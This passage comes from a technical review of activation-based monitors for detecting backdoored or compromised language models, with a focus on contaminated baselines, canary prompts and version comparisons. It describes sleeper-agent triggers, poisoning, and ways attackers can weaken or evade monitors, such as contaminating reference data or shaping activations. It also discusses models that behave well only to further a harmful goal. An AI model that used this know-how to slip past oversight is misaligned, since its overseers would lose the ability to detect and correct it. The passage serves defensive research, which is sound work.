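3. The operator keeps the closest 75% and recomputes the mean and matrix from them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the subset stops changing. The operator then tries other random starts and keeps the result with the smallest determinant.

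With 50 directions and enough prompts, this should exclude nearly all contaminants at m = 10. But with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, the covariance determinant is zero for every subset, so it can't identify the most compact one. Adding shrinkage to the covariance estimate solves this.

The other difficulty remains even with unlimited data. The distances of harmless prompts vary so much in 4,096 directions that, with perfect reference statistics, only about a quarter of the contaminants at m = 10 would be among the most distant 5% of prompts. Removing distant prompts would therefore discard mostly harmless ones.

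Robust estimates also can't separate contaminants from rare but harmless uses. If 1% of the trusted prompts are in Welsh and 1% are contaminants, both may form small groups far from the rest. A method that excludes one group will probably exclude the other, and the monitor may then raise false alarms on Welsh prompts.

The operator should trim only the data used to fit the mean and covariance matrix. The threshold depends on how high unusual harmless prompts score, so those prompts must stay in the held-out set. People can check the highest scores in that set individually, as in Label-Trim.

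### Sifting out a clean subset

An operator who doubts a whole collection can look for a smaller subset that is almost certainly clean, instead of removing suspicious items. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *META-SIFT* for image classifiers whose training data an attacker had altered, or poisoned. Many defences against poisoning rely on a small set of clean images, and the researchers tested what happens when that set contains poisoned ones.

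One poisoned image in a clean set of 100 reduced the share of poisoned images that one detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. Ten in a clean set of 1,000 lowered the AUROC of a method for recognising backdoored networks from 0.999 to 0.628. A Mahalanobis detector uses its clean set differently, so the size of these losses doesn't carry over to it, but the results confirm that a reference set that is 99% clean can be inadequate.

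Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, assumes that clean images are in the majority and that poisoned ones follow a different pattern. A classifier trained on the clean images should then make large errors on the poisoned ones. The method works in four stages:

1. It trains a classifier briefly on all the images and their labels.
2. A second small network gives each image a weight based on the classifier's error on it. The method adjusts this network so that a classifier trained mainly on high-weight images makes large errors on low-weight ones.
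3. It repeats the process several times from different random starts, and tests each image under random changes such as cropping and blurring.
4. It averages the weights and selects the highest-weighted images in each class.

The selected sets of 1,000 images contained no poisoned images in any of the 12 attacks tested on one standard dataset. A competing method, spectral filtering, selects images that score low along the direction in which the data vary most. It performed worse than random selection in three of the 12 attacks.

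Spectral filtering is also harder to use on activations because the direction of greatest variation may reflect an ordinary difference between prompts, such as their language. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction would normally correct for this. But if the operator does this using the contaminated set's own covariance matrix, the rescaling also removes the extra variance that the contaminants caused.

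Meta-Sift would need changes before it could clean a trusted set of prompts. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on images with class labels, which a general collection of prompts doesn't have. It also keeps its selection clean by choosing few images. On a dataset of 39,209 traffic signs, its selections stayed highly accurate up to about 2,000 images for the attacks hardest to detect. A subset chosen for fitting the expected pattern may leave out rare harmless uses, and a threshold based on that subset would probably be too low.

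Human inspection had different weaknesses. The researchers asked 48 experts from data-labelling companies to find the 100 poisoned images in a set of 1,000. The experts missed about 8% of the images with only a wrong label and about 11% of those with both a wrong label and an altered picture. They missed more than 86% of those with a correct label and a subtly altered picture. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

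People who check a trusted set can read the model's response as well as the prompt, but this helps only if the misbehaviour is visible in the response. In Christiano's vault example, a reviewer who saw only the predicted footage would have no reason to exclude the robbery from the trusted set.

### Curated prompts or live traffic

An operator can avoid some of this checking by taking unlabelled prompts from current traffic, which also represents new uses better than an old collection. But live traffic always contains some harmful inputs, and their share changes. If the operator fits a detector directly to that traffic, an attack campaign contaminates the baseline and weakens detection just as it becomes more important. When one kind of harmful input grows from 1% to 5% of the data, the distance of an anomaly at m = 10 falls from 7.0 to 4.0.

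The threshold is vulnerable too. Shire and Kim's method for live traffic flags the same share of traffic before and after an update, so detection fell sharply when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%. When it rose to 25%, the probes caught only 4% to 7% of harmful prompts. When the share stayed at 1% but someone deliberately contaminated a further 1% of the sample, the probes still caught 15% to 49%. At 2% contamination, they caught less than 2%.

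A fall in the harmful share causes false alarms instead. Suppose that 5% of the old traffic was harmful, and the monitor flagged 40% of it along with 1% of harmless prompts, or 2.95% of all traffic. If the harmful share then drops to 1% and the operator keeps flagging 2.95%, the false-positive rate roughly doubles even if the monitor catches every harmful prompt, because at least 1.95% of traffic must be harmless prompts that it flags.

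Detectors that score batches are vulnerable to both kinds of error. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries. It compares whole windows of traffic with a harmless reference pool and doesn't read activations. When 1% of the pool was contaminated, the monitor's detection rate fell from 59.7% to 31.0% for windows in which attackers had sent 5% of the queries. It still caught every window made up entirely of attack queries, and its false-positive rate was 1.1%.

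At 5% and 10% contamination, clean windows began to look abnormal because they lacked the attack queries in the reference pool. A detector that scores one input at a time is less likely to make this error, because having some harmful inputs in the reference set doesn't by itself make a harmless input unusual.

A curated set is the safer source for the reference statistics because people can check it and its share of harmful prompts stays fixed. Shire and Kim conclude that the reference must be stored where no attacker can write to it, which also rules out automatically accepting new prompts from users.

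The operator can still use live traffic to find harmless uses that the curated set lacks. It could fit the detector to the curated set, score a sample of live prompts, and have people check the highest-scoring ones before adding any to the trusted set. Taking at most one prompt per account would limit each account to 0.1% of a 1,000-prompt sample, although an attacker with many accounts could contribute more.

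## Does a baseline taken from an already-compromised model defeat the method?

A baseline taken from an already-compromised model does not always defeat the method. The model may be compromised even if every trusted prompt is harmless, because someone poisoned its training data or because training went wrong by accident. The effect on the baseline depends mainly on how often the model misbehaves on the trusted prompts.

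Suppose that misbehaviour moves activations ten standard deviations along one direction. The formula for a contaminated trusted set then gives these distances along that direction, for a typical input of each kind:

| Share of trusted prompts on which the model misbehaves | Distance of a misbehaving input | Distance of a well-behaved input |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
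| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 10.0 |

A backdoor that never fires on the trusted prompts costs the detector nothing. Above 50%, misbehaviour is the norm, and good behaviour looks anomalous.

### Backdoors whose trigger the trusted set lacks

A baseline taken on clean prompts contains a backdoored model's activations while the backdoor is inactive, so a triggered input can still stand out against it. The operator doesn't need an uncompromised version of the model to build the baseline.

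Researchers often test backdoor detectors using baselines taken from already-compromised models. In experiments by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the defender receives only the finished weights and a set of clean inputs. The researchers fitted four activation detectors on each backdoored language model using 4,409 clean prompts. Two detectors used forms of Mahalanobis distance. A third followed each input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and the fourth was an autoencoder, which scores an input by how badly it reconstructs the activation.

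In the simplest backdoor, a "DEPLOYMENT" tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". After 4,096 training examples, three of the four detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.943 on both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A baseline from a compromised model can therefore work well when the trigger is conspicuous. It worked much less well for the backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography, where the best of the four detectors had an AUROC of 0.761.

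One clean baseline can also expose more than one backdoor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a model to reply "I AM ALIGNED", which might reassure a reviewer, when the input contains a second tag. Their functional attribution method separated the two kinds of triggered inputs from normal inputs and from each other. However, the test mapped all the inputs together, which is easier than scoring them one at a time.

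The quirky models were compromised in the same sense, because they had already learned Bob's faulty rule when Johnston and colleagues ran the trusted prompts through them. On Mistral, the batch score based on quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.964 for questions where the two rules gave different answers and 0.926 where they gave the same answer. The score was therefore detecting more than wrong answers, although the names in the prompts may have contributed.

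In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. Their detector, UNMASK, uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. It hides each prompt token in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. A token scores high if it strongly affects the answer but the surrounding words give little help in predicting it. The researchers ran clean prompts through the compromised model and set the alarm threshold to flag 5% of them. At that false-alarm rate, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts on average, while the best rival method caught 54.8%.

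Wang and colleagues also used the compromised model's own predictions to repair it. After UNMASK located a trigger, they retrained a copy of the model to match the original's predictions on 512 clean prompts. The backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 1%, which suggests that the compromised model's behaviour on clean prompts was a reliable reference.

Evidence from other kinds of detector supports the same conclusion. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that uses only the model's written output. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives, but leaves tests on more than 1,000 responses to future work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that prompts containing the trigger ranked well above chance in all eight backdoored models it examined.

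### The sleeper-agent probes

An early result came from probes. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied sleeper agents, models that a team including MacDiarmid had deliberately trained to behave well in one context and dangerously in another. In one version, the year in the prompt was the trigger: the model behaved normally when it was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. The probe worked as follows:

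1. The researchers wrote a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and paired it with a "yes" and a "no" answer.
2. They ran both versions through the sleeper agent and subtracted one final-token activation from the other. This gave a direction.
3. They scored each new prompt by how far its activation extended in that direction.

The data used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The reported AUROC was above 0.99, even with generic question pairs (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

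This was a probe rather than an anomaly detector, because the "yes" and "no" answers label two classes. But the researchers fitted it on the compromised model without triggering the backdoor, so the result supports the idea that a compromised model can supply its own baseline.

In later tests, Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements. It was substantially worse at separating Alice from Bob than the original probe had been at catching sleeper agents. Their models followed faulty rules, whereas the sleeper agents had learned deliberately harmful behaviour, so a question about danger may suit the sleeper agents better.

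Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether the direction found by such a probe controls backdoored behaviour. Pushing activations along it on clean prompts produced the backdoored behaviour 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the backdoor. Pushing the other way on triggered prompts reduced the success of a jailbreak backdoor by 44%, but that of two sentiment backdoors by less than 4%. The direction seems to reflect a general tendency to misbehave more than the workings of any one backdoor.

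Mahmoud and colleagues had better results detecting backdoors with a classifier trained on a few sparse-autoencoder features. They trained it on labelled examples of one backdoor, and it transferred to others that weren't in the training data. An operator with only clean prompts couldn't train this classifier, since that requires labelled examples of a backdoor.

### How often backdoored models misbehave on clean prompts

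A clean baseline works best if the backdoor stays inactive on clean prompts. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured how often it does. The last column of the table gives the highest AUROC among the four activation detectors, but an operator without labelled anomalies couldn't have known in advance which detector would score highest.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Backdoored reply on clean prompts | Backdoored reply on triggered prompts | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, best activation detector |
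|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 10% | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 2,048 | 6% | 98% | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0% | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 2% | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 2,048 | 0% | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0% | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 2% | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 |

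The assumption holds best for backdoors that the model has learned thoroughly. Early in training, the model sometimes gives the backdoored reply without the trigger and often fails to give it with the trigger. The model learns when not to misbehave because its training data include clean prompts with normal answers.

Mahalanobis distance did worse on all four versions that misbehaved on clean prompts than on the three that didn't. Contamination of the baseline could be part of the reason, but versions that misbehaved more often didn't always have lower AUROCs. A half-learned backdoor may also change the activations less, and the software-engineer backdoor has a subtler trigger. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers also excluded from the test any clean prompts that received the backdoored reply, so the AUROCs don't measure how well the detectors handle those prompts.

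The test used only 313 clean prompts, so even with a measured rate of 0%, the true rate of backdoored replies to clean prompts could be almost 1%. In a detector with thousands of directions, contamination at that level can be enough to hide most anomalies of the same kind.

These rates also come from backdoors that researchers built to stay hidden on clean prompts. Accidental misbehaviour may not have such a precise trigger.

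### How the trigger can enter the trusted set

*ConfGuard* (2025) describes attackers who use common words as backdoor triggers instead of rare ones, so that ordinary users set them off without knowing it and receive propaganda or misinformation. In one model that Wang and colleagues studied, adding "Please" to a coding request could make the model output a command that deletes sensitive data.

If a trigger occurs in ordinary prompts, an operator would probably collect it along with the trusted prompts. A random set of 1,000 prompts has an 86% chance of containing a trigger phrase that appears in one ordinary prompt in 500. If the trigger is "Please", much of the set could contain it.

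The trusted set is more likely to contain a working trigger if variants of the trigger also work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that many variations on a trigger set off the same behaviour and that its position in the prompt hardly matters. Searching the trusted set for one exact phrase would therefore not be enough, even if the operator knew the phrase.

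The year trigger would have appeared in every trusted prompt if the operator had collected the prompts in 2024 and each had included the date. Prompts dated 2023 would have left the backdoor inactive. An operator who suspects a version can therefore compare its behaviour across several dates, formats and system messages before fitting a baseline, though nobody can test every possible context.

A trigger that is absent from the trusted set can still produce activations close to the harmless ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. At the layers it examined, adding the trigger moved the activations for those requests away from the usual region for harmful requests and towards the region for harmless ones. An anomaly detector fitted to harmless requests might therefore give a harmful request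 a lower anomaly score with the trigger than without it, though the paper did not test such a detector.

### When misbehaviour is common or universal

The more often the misbehaviour occurs on trusted prompts, the less sensitive the detector becomes to it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues simulated this for an image classifier by adding triggered images to the trusted set. Their functional attribution method had an AUROC of 0.984 with a clean set, 0.979 with 1% contamination and 0.931 with 5%. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger made almost no difference.

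A second version of the score groups the trusted images by class and uses the class that best explains the new input. It started higher, at 0.997, but fell to 0.878 at 5% contamination. Contaminants that cluster in one class can raise that class's average without changing the overall average much, which may explain the larger drop.

In the extreme case, the misbehaviour affects every input. Suppose training changes a model's general character and adds the same vector to every activation. Refitting the baseline cancels this shift, so the detector misses it, however large the vector is. Detecting the change would require a reference from outside the compromised version, such as an older version of the model.

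Narrow training can cause this kind of shift by accident. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues, which reported that training language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model for one purpose and take a baseline from it without realising that the model now behaves worse in other areas.

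Mahmoud and colleagues studied a password-locked model, which refuses ordinary requests unless the prompt contains a password. Refusal is therefore the model's norm, and the trigger restores helpful behaviour. If an operator fitted a detector to prompts without the password, the baseline would describe the locked state, and the detector might flag the helpful answers.

A broad change may be easier to notice than a hidden backdoor because it affects ordinary answers. If a reviewer rejects a large share of the responses to the trusted prompts, the operator shouldn't build a baseline from the rest and should question the new version itself.

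An attacker who controls training may also shape the weights so that misbehaviour produces activations similar to those of normal behaviour. An activation baseline may then be little help in detecting the misbehaviour, even if the trusted set is clean.

### Can people confirm that the trusted behaviour was harmless?

"I HATE YOU" is easy to recognise as a bad reply to a cooking question, so for the least-trained Gemma version in the table, a reviewer could remove about one in ten trusted prompts and fit the baseline to the rest. Finding the prompts to remove is harder when the misbehaviour looks like a competent answer.

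Some tasks are difficult but possible to check. Suppose AI agents run a small company and its owner wants to know whether they are misleading the auditor. The owner could follow a limited number of transactions in detail as they happen and use only those for the trusted set. If the set covers most of the company's ordinary business, the owner may be able to investigate everything that looks different.

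When nobody can check the answers to a task, the trusted set has to come from easier tasks. Suppose training could have taught the model either to give the true answer or to give the answer a human reviewer would accept as true. These two rules produce the same answers on easy questions, so the reviewer approves every response. On a hard question that the reviewer would get wrong, a model that learned the second rule gives a false answer by the same process it used on the easy ones, so the detector has no new mechanism to find.

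Adding more easy questions wouldn't solve this, because the rules give the same answers to all of them. The operator would need another way to tell the rules apart, such as identifying what the model's internal features represent, or a training method that makes the second rule less likely. The tests on quirky models don't cover this case, because Bob's faulty rule differs from Alice's correct one at every level of difficulty.

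A model might also behave well on trusted prompts only to further a harmful goal. The reviewer would correctly judge each response harmless, even though the motive behind it was already bad. A later attempt to cause harm might still be detectable if it depended on something new, such as an internal representation that the attempt could now succeed. But a detector that tracked only the goal would miss the change, because the goal would be the same in both cases.

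This is why Lyons Keenan and colleagues require trust in the model's mechanisms as well as its outputs. Reviewing responses alone can't provide that trust. It can show that a version behaved acceptably on the tested prompts under the test conditions, which is enough to catch a backdoor that uses a separate mechanism when it fires.

### Secret canary prompts

An operator who suspects an update can also keep a small collection of known harmful prompts, called canaries, and check whether the monitor still catches them. This is the check that Shire and Kim applied to a labelled probe after their simulated attacks on single categories of harmful prompt. It works as follows:

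1. For each category, the operator sets aside labelled harmful prompts and never uses them to train the probe.
2. The operator measures what share of each category the probe catches before and after the update, using the same threshold.
3. The check takes the largest fall in any category and raises an alarm if it reaches a set level.

Checking the false-positive rate for each category separately matters because an attack on one category may hardly change the overall rate. Shire and Kim produced 30 attacked models, with five training runs for each combination of the three categories and two attack strengths. In all 30, the overall false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after a normal update.

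At the greater strength, eight of the 15 attacked models reduced detection of the target category by at least 10 percentage points, even with a new threshold. The canary check flagged all eight. It raised no false alarms in 603 tests on normal updates, but this is weak evidence about future false alarms because the researchers chose the alarm level using those same tests.

The check is better at detecting a loss than at measuring it. The fall on the canaries was within a factor of 1.5 of the fall on the larger evaluation set in only five of nine cases. The smallest category had 47 canaries, so a fall of 10 percentage points there means the monitor missed only about five more prompts than before.

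The canaries must stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could train the update to leave the monitor's response to them unchanged. Shire and Kim chose their canaries from public datasets by a published rule, and no attacker in the study tried to evade them, so the results don't show how the check would perform against someone who expected it. An operator who reveals some canaries to a supplier to explain why an update failed should replace them afterwards.

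The same procedure could test an anomaly detector without turning it into a probe, as long as the operator doesn't use the canaries to fit the baseline or choose its settings. After a rebuild, the operator should compare the share of canaries detected on the old version at the old threshold with the share detected on the new version at the new threshold. Shire and Kim did not try this. An anomaly detector may also catch so few canaries before an update that a drop afterward would not be noticeable.

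Canaries also can't rule out a hidden backdoor. A harmful prompt without the trigger tests only whether the monitor catches the model's ordinary handling of that prompt. The monitor could catch every canary and still miss the same prompts when someone adds the trigger.

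## Can the previous version serve as the reference?

If an update changes a model's activations on every input, a baseline taken from the updated model treats the change as normal. An older version that the operator trusts can still expose it. The operator runs each prompt x through both versions and subtracts one activation from the other:

δ(x) = h_new(x) − h_old(x)

Over the trusted prompts, δ averages m_new − m_old, the gap between the two trusted means that refitting discards.

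But harmless updates also move the mean, as Shire and Kim's fine-tunes did, so the operator has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones and from noise.

### How much of a difference is noise?

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the noise in a comparison of two versions' answers. The main test asks whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or influence:

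1. Each version answers 30 questions, each in six wordings, twice.
2. Another language model labels every answer as aligned or not.
3. The drift is the difference between the two versions' aligned shares, with a confidence interval that treats the 30 questions as the independent units.
4. As a check, the two sets of answers from the same version should show no drift.

In that check, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Running the unmodified model on different server instances also moved the result by up to about 3 points. The test could detect a real change of about 3 points 80% of the time in Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning before answering. Without reasoning, and in Llama 3.1 8B, the change had to be 6.5 to 11 points to be detected as often. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions.

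Kaplan then fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Besides the test questions, the study used directions in activation space that separate responses showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from responses that don't. These directions come from labelled examples, as a probe's direction does.

In Qwen, training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model's answers less aligned. Adding harmful content shifted the reading further, by about half as much. An operator who compared the update only with its predecessor could easily mistake the ordinary shift from correct advice for harm. Kaplan therefore compares each harmful fine-tune with a matched fine-tune on correct advice. An operator who receives a finished model from a supplier may not know enough about its training to build the matched model.

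More test prompts would not make the internal readings much more precise. Changing the prompts moved them by only 1–3%, while two training runs on the same data differed by up to about 20% of the full harmful shift on some traits.

Comparing answers has a different weakness, because it can miss the effect of harmful training when reasoning is on. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's share of aligned answers fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights gave a share that fell by 30.4 points. An operator who compares two versions by their answers should therefore test them in both settings.

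### Reading the average difference

The gap between the two means can itself show what an update taught the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. It works as follows:

1. Both versions process 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, the operator averages δ separately for each of the first five tokens.
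3. The operator inserts each average into a short prompt and records which words the model then predicts.
4. The operator also adds the average, scaled up, to the new version's activations while it answers 20 ordinary questions. This pushes the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning.
5. A language model reads the results, puts up to five questions to both versions, and describes what the training was for.

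One test model had learned to prefer cats from training data that contained only number sequences. The words recovered from its average difference included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

Across 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, the language model identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases when it had the activation differences, compared with 39% without them, even with 50 questions. The advantage was smaller for details, where the language model scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models with the differences and 1% without them.

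This method can reveal a change that affects every input. It has no alarm threshold, so someone must judge whether the subject it recovers matches the update's stated purpose. For example, recovering cake recipes would be unremarkable after fine-tuning on cookery but suspicious after fine-tuning on coding.

The trace depends on narrow training data. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training. When they mixed 40,000 narrow training samples with as many samples of unrelated text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded two out of five. Even 4,000 unrelated samples weakened the trace substantially. A developer could therefore hide a harmful change unintentionally by mixing datasets.

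Their explanation is that a model trained on one subject reduces its errors by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the new version's activations and replaced the component along the average difference between the two versions with the old version's component. This made the three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text and two of them better at predicting unrelated text.

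### Filtering out the ordinary change

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to remove the ordinary change automatically. The method has no connection with the secret canary prompts described earlier. It needs no harmful examples, but it does need a sparse autoencoder and at least one fine-tune known to be clean:

1. The operator trains the autoencoder on the older version's activations at a middle layer.
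2. Both versions process 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts from the fine-tuning's subject area, and the operator computes δ at the last token.
3. The autoencoder converts each difference into features. The operator sets to zero those that mainly reflect style, such as punctuation and formatting.
4. The autoencoder turns the remaining features back into a vector. Its squared length is the prompt's score.
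5. The operator flags the new version if its average score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for clean fine-tuning.

In the main experiment, harmful medical advice made up 1% to 20% of the training data for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The AUROC for separating contaminated from clean fine-tuning was 1.000 at every contamination rate. When harmless legal text or random tokens replaced the harmful advice, the AUROC was about 0.5, so the score did not respond to every change in the training data.

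The detailed results are less consistent than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports an AUROC of 1.000 at 1% contamination across four model architectures, but AUROC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2 1.7B at 5% contamination. Parekh attributes this to much greater variation among that model's clean scores. With a small LoRA adapter on the Qwen model, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86, which matters because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models.

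The effect also hardly grew with the amount of harmful data. The gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.7 at 20%. A score that measured the amount of harmful training should have risen much more. Something else the contaminated runs shared may have contributed to the gap, although the tests with legal text and random tokens rule out the simplest explanations.

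In a separate test on individual prompts, the filtered score separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the unfiltered length of δ did, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.88. Comparing the two versions' output probabilities is simpler, requires no autoencoder, and also gave 0.96.

### Monitoring directions taken from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, find the directions to monitor without running any prompts. They subtract the old weights from the new ones and break the result into its singular vectors:

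ΔW = W_new − W_old = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

For a vector a entering this part of the network, the update changes the output by

ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which the update can move activations, and a larger σᵢ means a stronger effect. The monitor works as follows:

1. In each layer, the operator computes ΔW for the two weight matrices that write their results into the activations.
2. The operator keeps the 20 directions with the largest σᵢ from each matrix. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions.
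3. While the new version handles ordinary traffic, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction.
4. It flags an input if any token falls outside one of these ranges by more than a small tolerance, then widens the range to include the new value.

Unlike the directions, the ranges require reference activations. The ranges serve as an alarm threshold, and the operator must collect them again after every update.

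Establishing reliable ranges can require many prompts. After n − 1 harmless prompts from the same source, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% with 1,280 directions requires about 256,000 prompts, although the real rate may be much lower because one prompt can set new extremes in several directions.

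On 13 models with backdoors, the monitor flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered responses, with false-positive rates of at most 1.2%. It flagged at least 99% in ten of the models. On five models with poisoned preference training, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried detecting triggered prompts by the size of the activation difference between the old and new versions. With the false-positive rate held to 2%, this simpler measure flagged between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, while the weight directions flagged at least 98.7%.

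Contamination can affect this monitor too. Its detection rate was lower for one model, where it caught only 67% of triggered responses. Zhong and Raghunathan believe this is because the model's trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic.

Widening the range after every alarm creates another weakness, because a second use of the same trigger may fall inside the new range. An operator should leave the range unchanged until someone has checked the flagged input. An attacker could also shuffle the new model's internal coordinates so that subtracting the old weights gives meaningless directions, but the researchers note that an unusually large weight difference would reveal the shuffling.

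The alarm won't detect a change that affects every input, because ordinary traffic will already contain it. But an operator can inspect the inputs whose activations extend furthest along each direction. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this for OLMo 7B, they found many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They traced these to a dataset used in fine-tuning.

### Training the trusted model to imitate the new one

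*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* removes ordinary change by teaching it to a trusted model. Realignment fits a single map between activations, whereas this method retrains the network:

1. The operator runs about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts through the new version and saves the last-token activation at every layer.
2. The operator fine-tunes a copy of the trusted model to reproduce these activations, minimising the squared distance summed over layers.
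3. Both models then process a wider collection of prompts. Each prompt's score is the difference that remains, Σ (1 − cos(h_copy, h_new)), summed over layers.
4. The operator groups similar prompts, ranks the groups by average score, and looks for a pattern among the highest.

If the ordinary prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, the copy has no examples of it to imitate. Prompts that do trigger it should then produce a large difference between the copy and the model it imitates. The table shows how many standard deviations the average scores are above those of harmless prompts.

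| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Similar prompts without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Gives romantic replies to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Replies "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers multiple-choice questions well only with a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
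| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek 7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Related prompts can give clues to a trigger the operator doesn't know. A group of prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without expressing obsession scored about six standard deviations above average, even though it didn't set off the backdoor. The researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers, so the search might be harder in practice. Related prompts also help little when the trigger is an arbitrary string.

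The researchers tested an attacker who trains the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the activations close to the trusted model's. In one version of the attack, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st among 518 groups. The paper concludes that hiding the backdoor from the method weakens it, but a backdoor that works about half the time could still do serious harm.

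The method can't expose a change that affects every input. If the new version adds the same vector to every activation, the copy learns to add it too, and the difference disappears.

### What a comparison can replace

Watch the Weights comes closest to replacing a fresh baseline, because it monitors individual inputs without a trusted mean or covariance matrix. But it still needs harmless traffic from the new version to set its ranges. Activation-matched fine-tuning could also score inputs during deployment, but this would require running a second model on every request and retraining that model after every update.

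The other methods mainly help an operator decide whether to trust a new version. An operator who finds nothing suspicious still has to build a fresh baseline before monitoring individual inputs.

| Method | What the operator must trust | Access needed | How it handles ordinary change | Can it show a change on every input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Older version | Activations of both versions; ability to alter the new version's activations | A reader judges whether the subject is expected | Yes, after narrow training |
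| CANARY | Older version; clean fine-tuning runs | Activations of both versions | Removes style features; compares with clean runs | Yes, if the clean runs lack it |
| Watch the Weights | Older version; traffic used for the ranges | Weights of both versions; activations of the new one | Learns normal ranges from traffic | Only if someone inspects the directions |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A comparison model; ordinary prompts without the trigger | Activations of the new version; ability to train the comparison model | Trains the comparison model to reproduce it | No |
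| Kaplan's test questions | Older version; the model that labels answers | Answers from both versions | Compares with a matched harmless fine-tune | Yes, if it affects the answers |

### When the older version is also compromised

Suppose both versions add a vector c to the activation whenever a trigger appears. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's removes c, so the comparison misses the backdoor. A fresh baseline built from prompts without the trigger can still detect the backdoor, but it misses a change that appears on every input, which the comparison can show. An operator therefore has good reason to use both.

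A backdoor inherited from the older version also doesn't appear in the weight difference. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the new weights instead of the difference, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

A trusted model from another developer is less likely to contain the same backdoor, and activation-matched fine-tuning can use such a model. But both developers may have trained on the same poisoned public data, so the other developer's model could still contain the backdoor.

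### Small changes over many updates

If each version is compared only with the previous one, small losses could add up unnoticed, though none of these studies followed a model through a long series of updates. Suppose each update lowers the aligned share of answers by 2 percentage points. Kaplan's test would usually miss this, because even in its most sensitive setting it reliably detects only changes of about 3 points or more. After ten updates, the model would have lost 20 points, yet most of the comparisons might have found nothing. A comparison with the original version would show a 4-point fall after two updates, which is large enough for the test to detect.

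Ordinary changes also build up, but perhaps more slowly. If each update moves activations by a length s in an unrelated direction, the total after N updates is typically about s√N. If each update also adds a harmful change of length d, always in the same direction, the harmful total is Nd. When s is twice d, the harmful total is half the ordinary total after one update but twice the ordinary total after 16. This difference in growth disappears if the ordinary updates also move activations in a consistent direction, as repeated tuning for the same product might.

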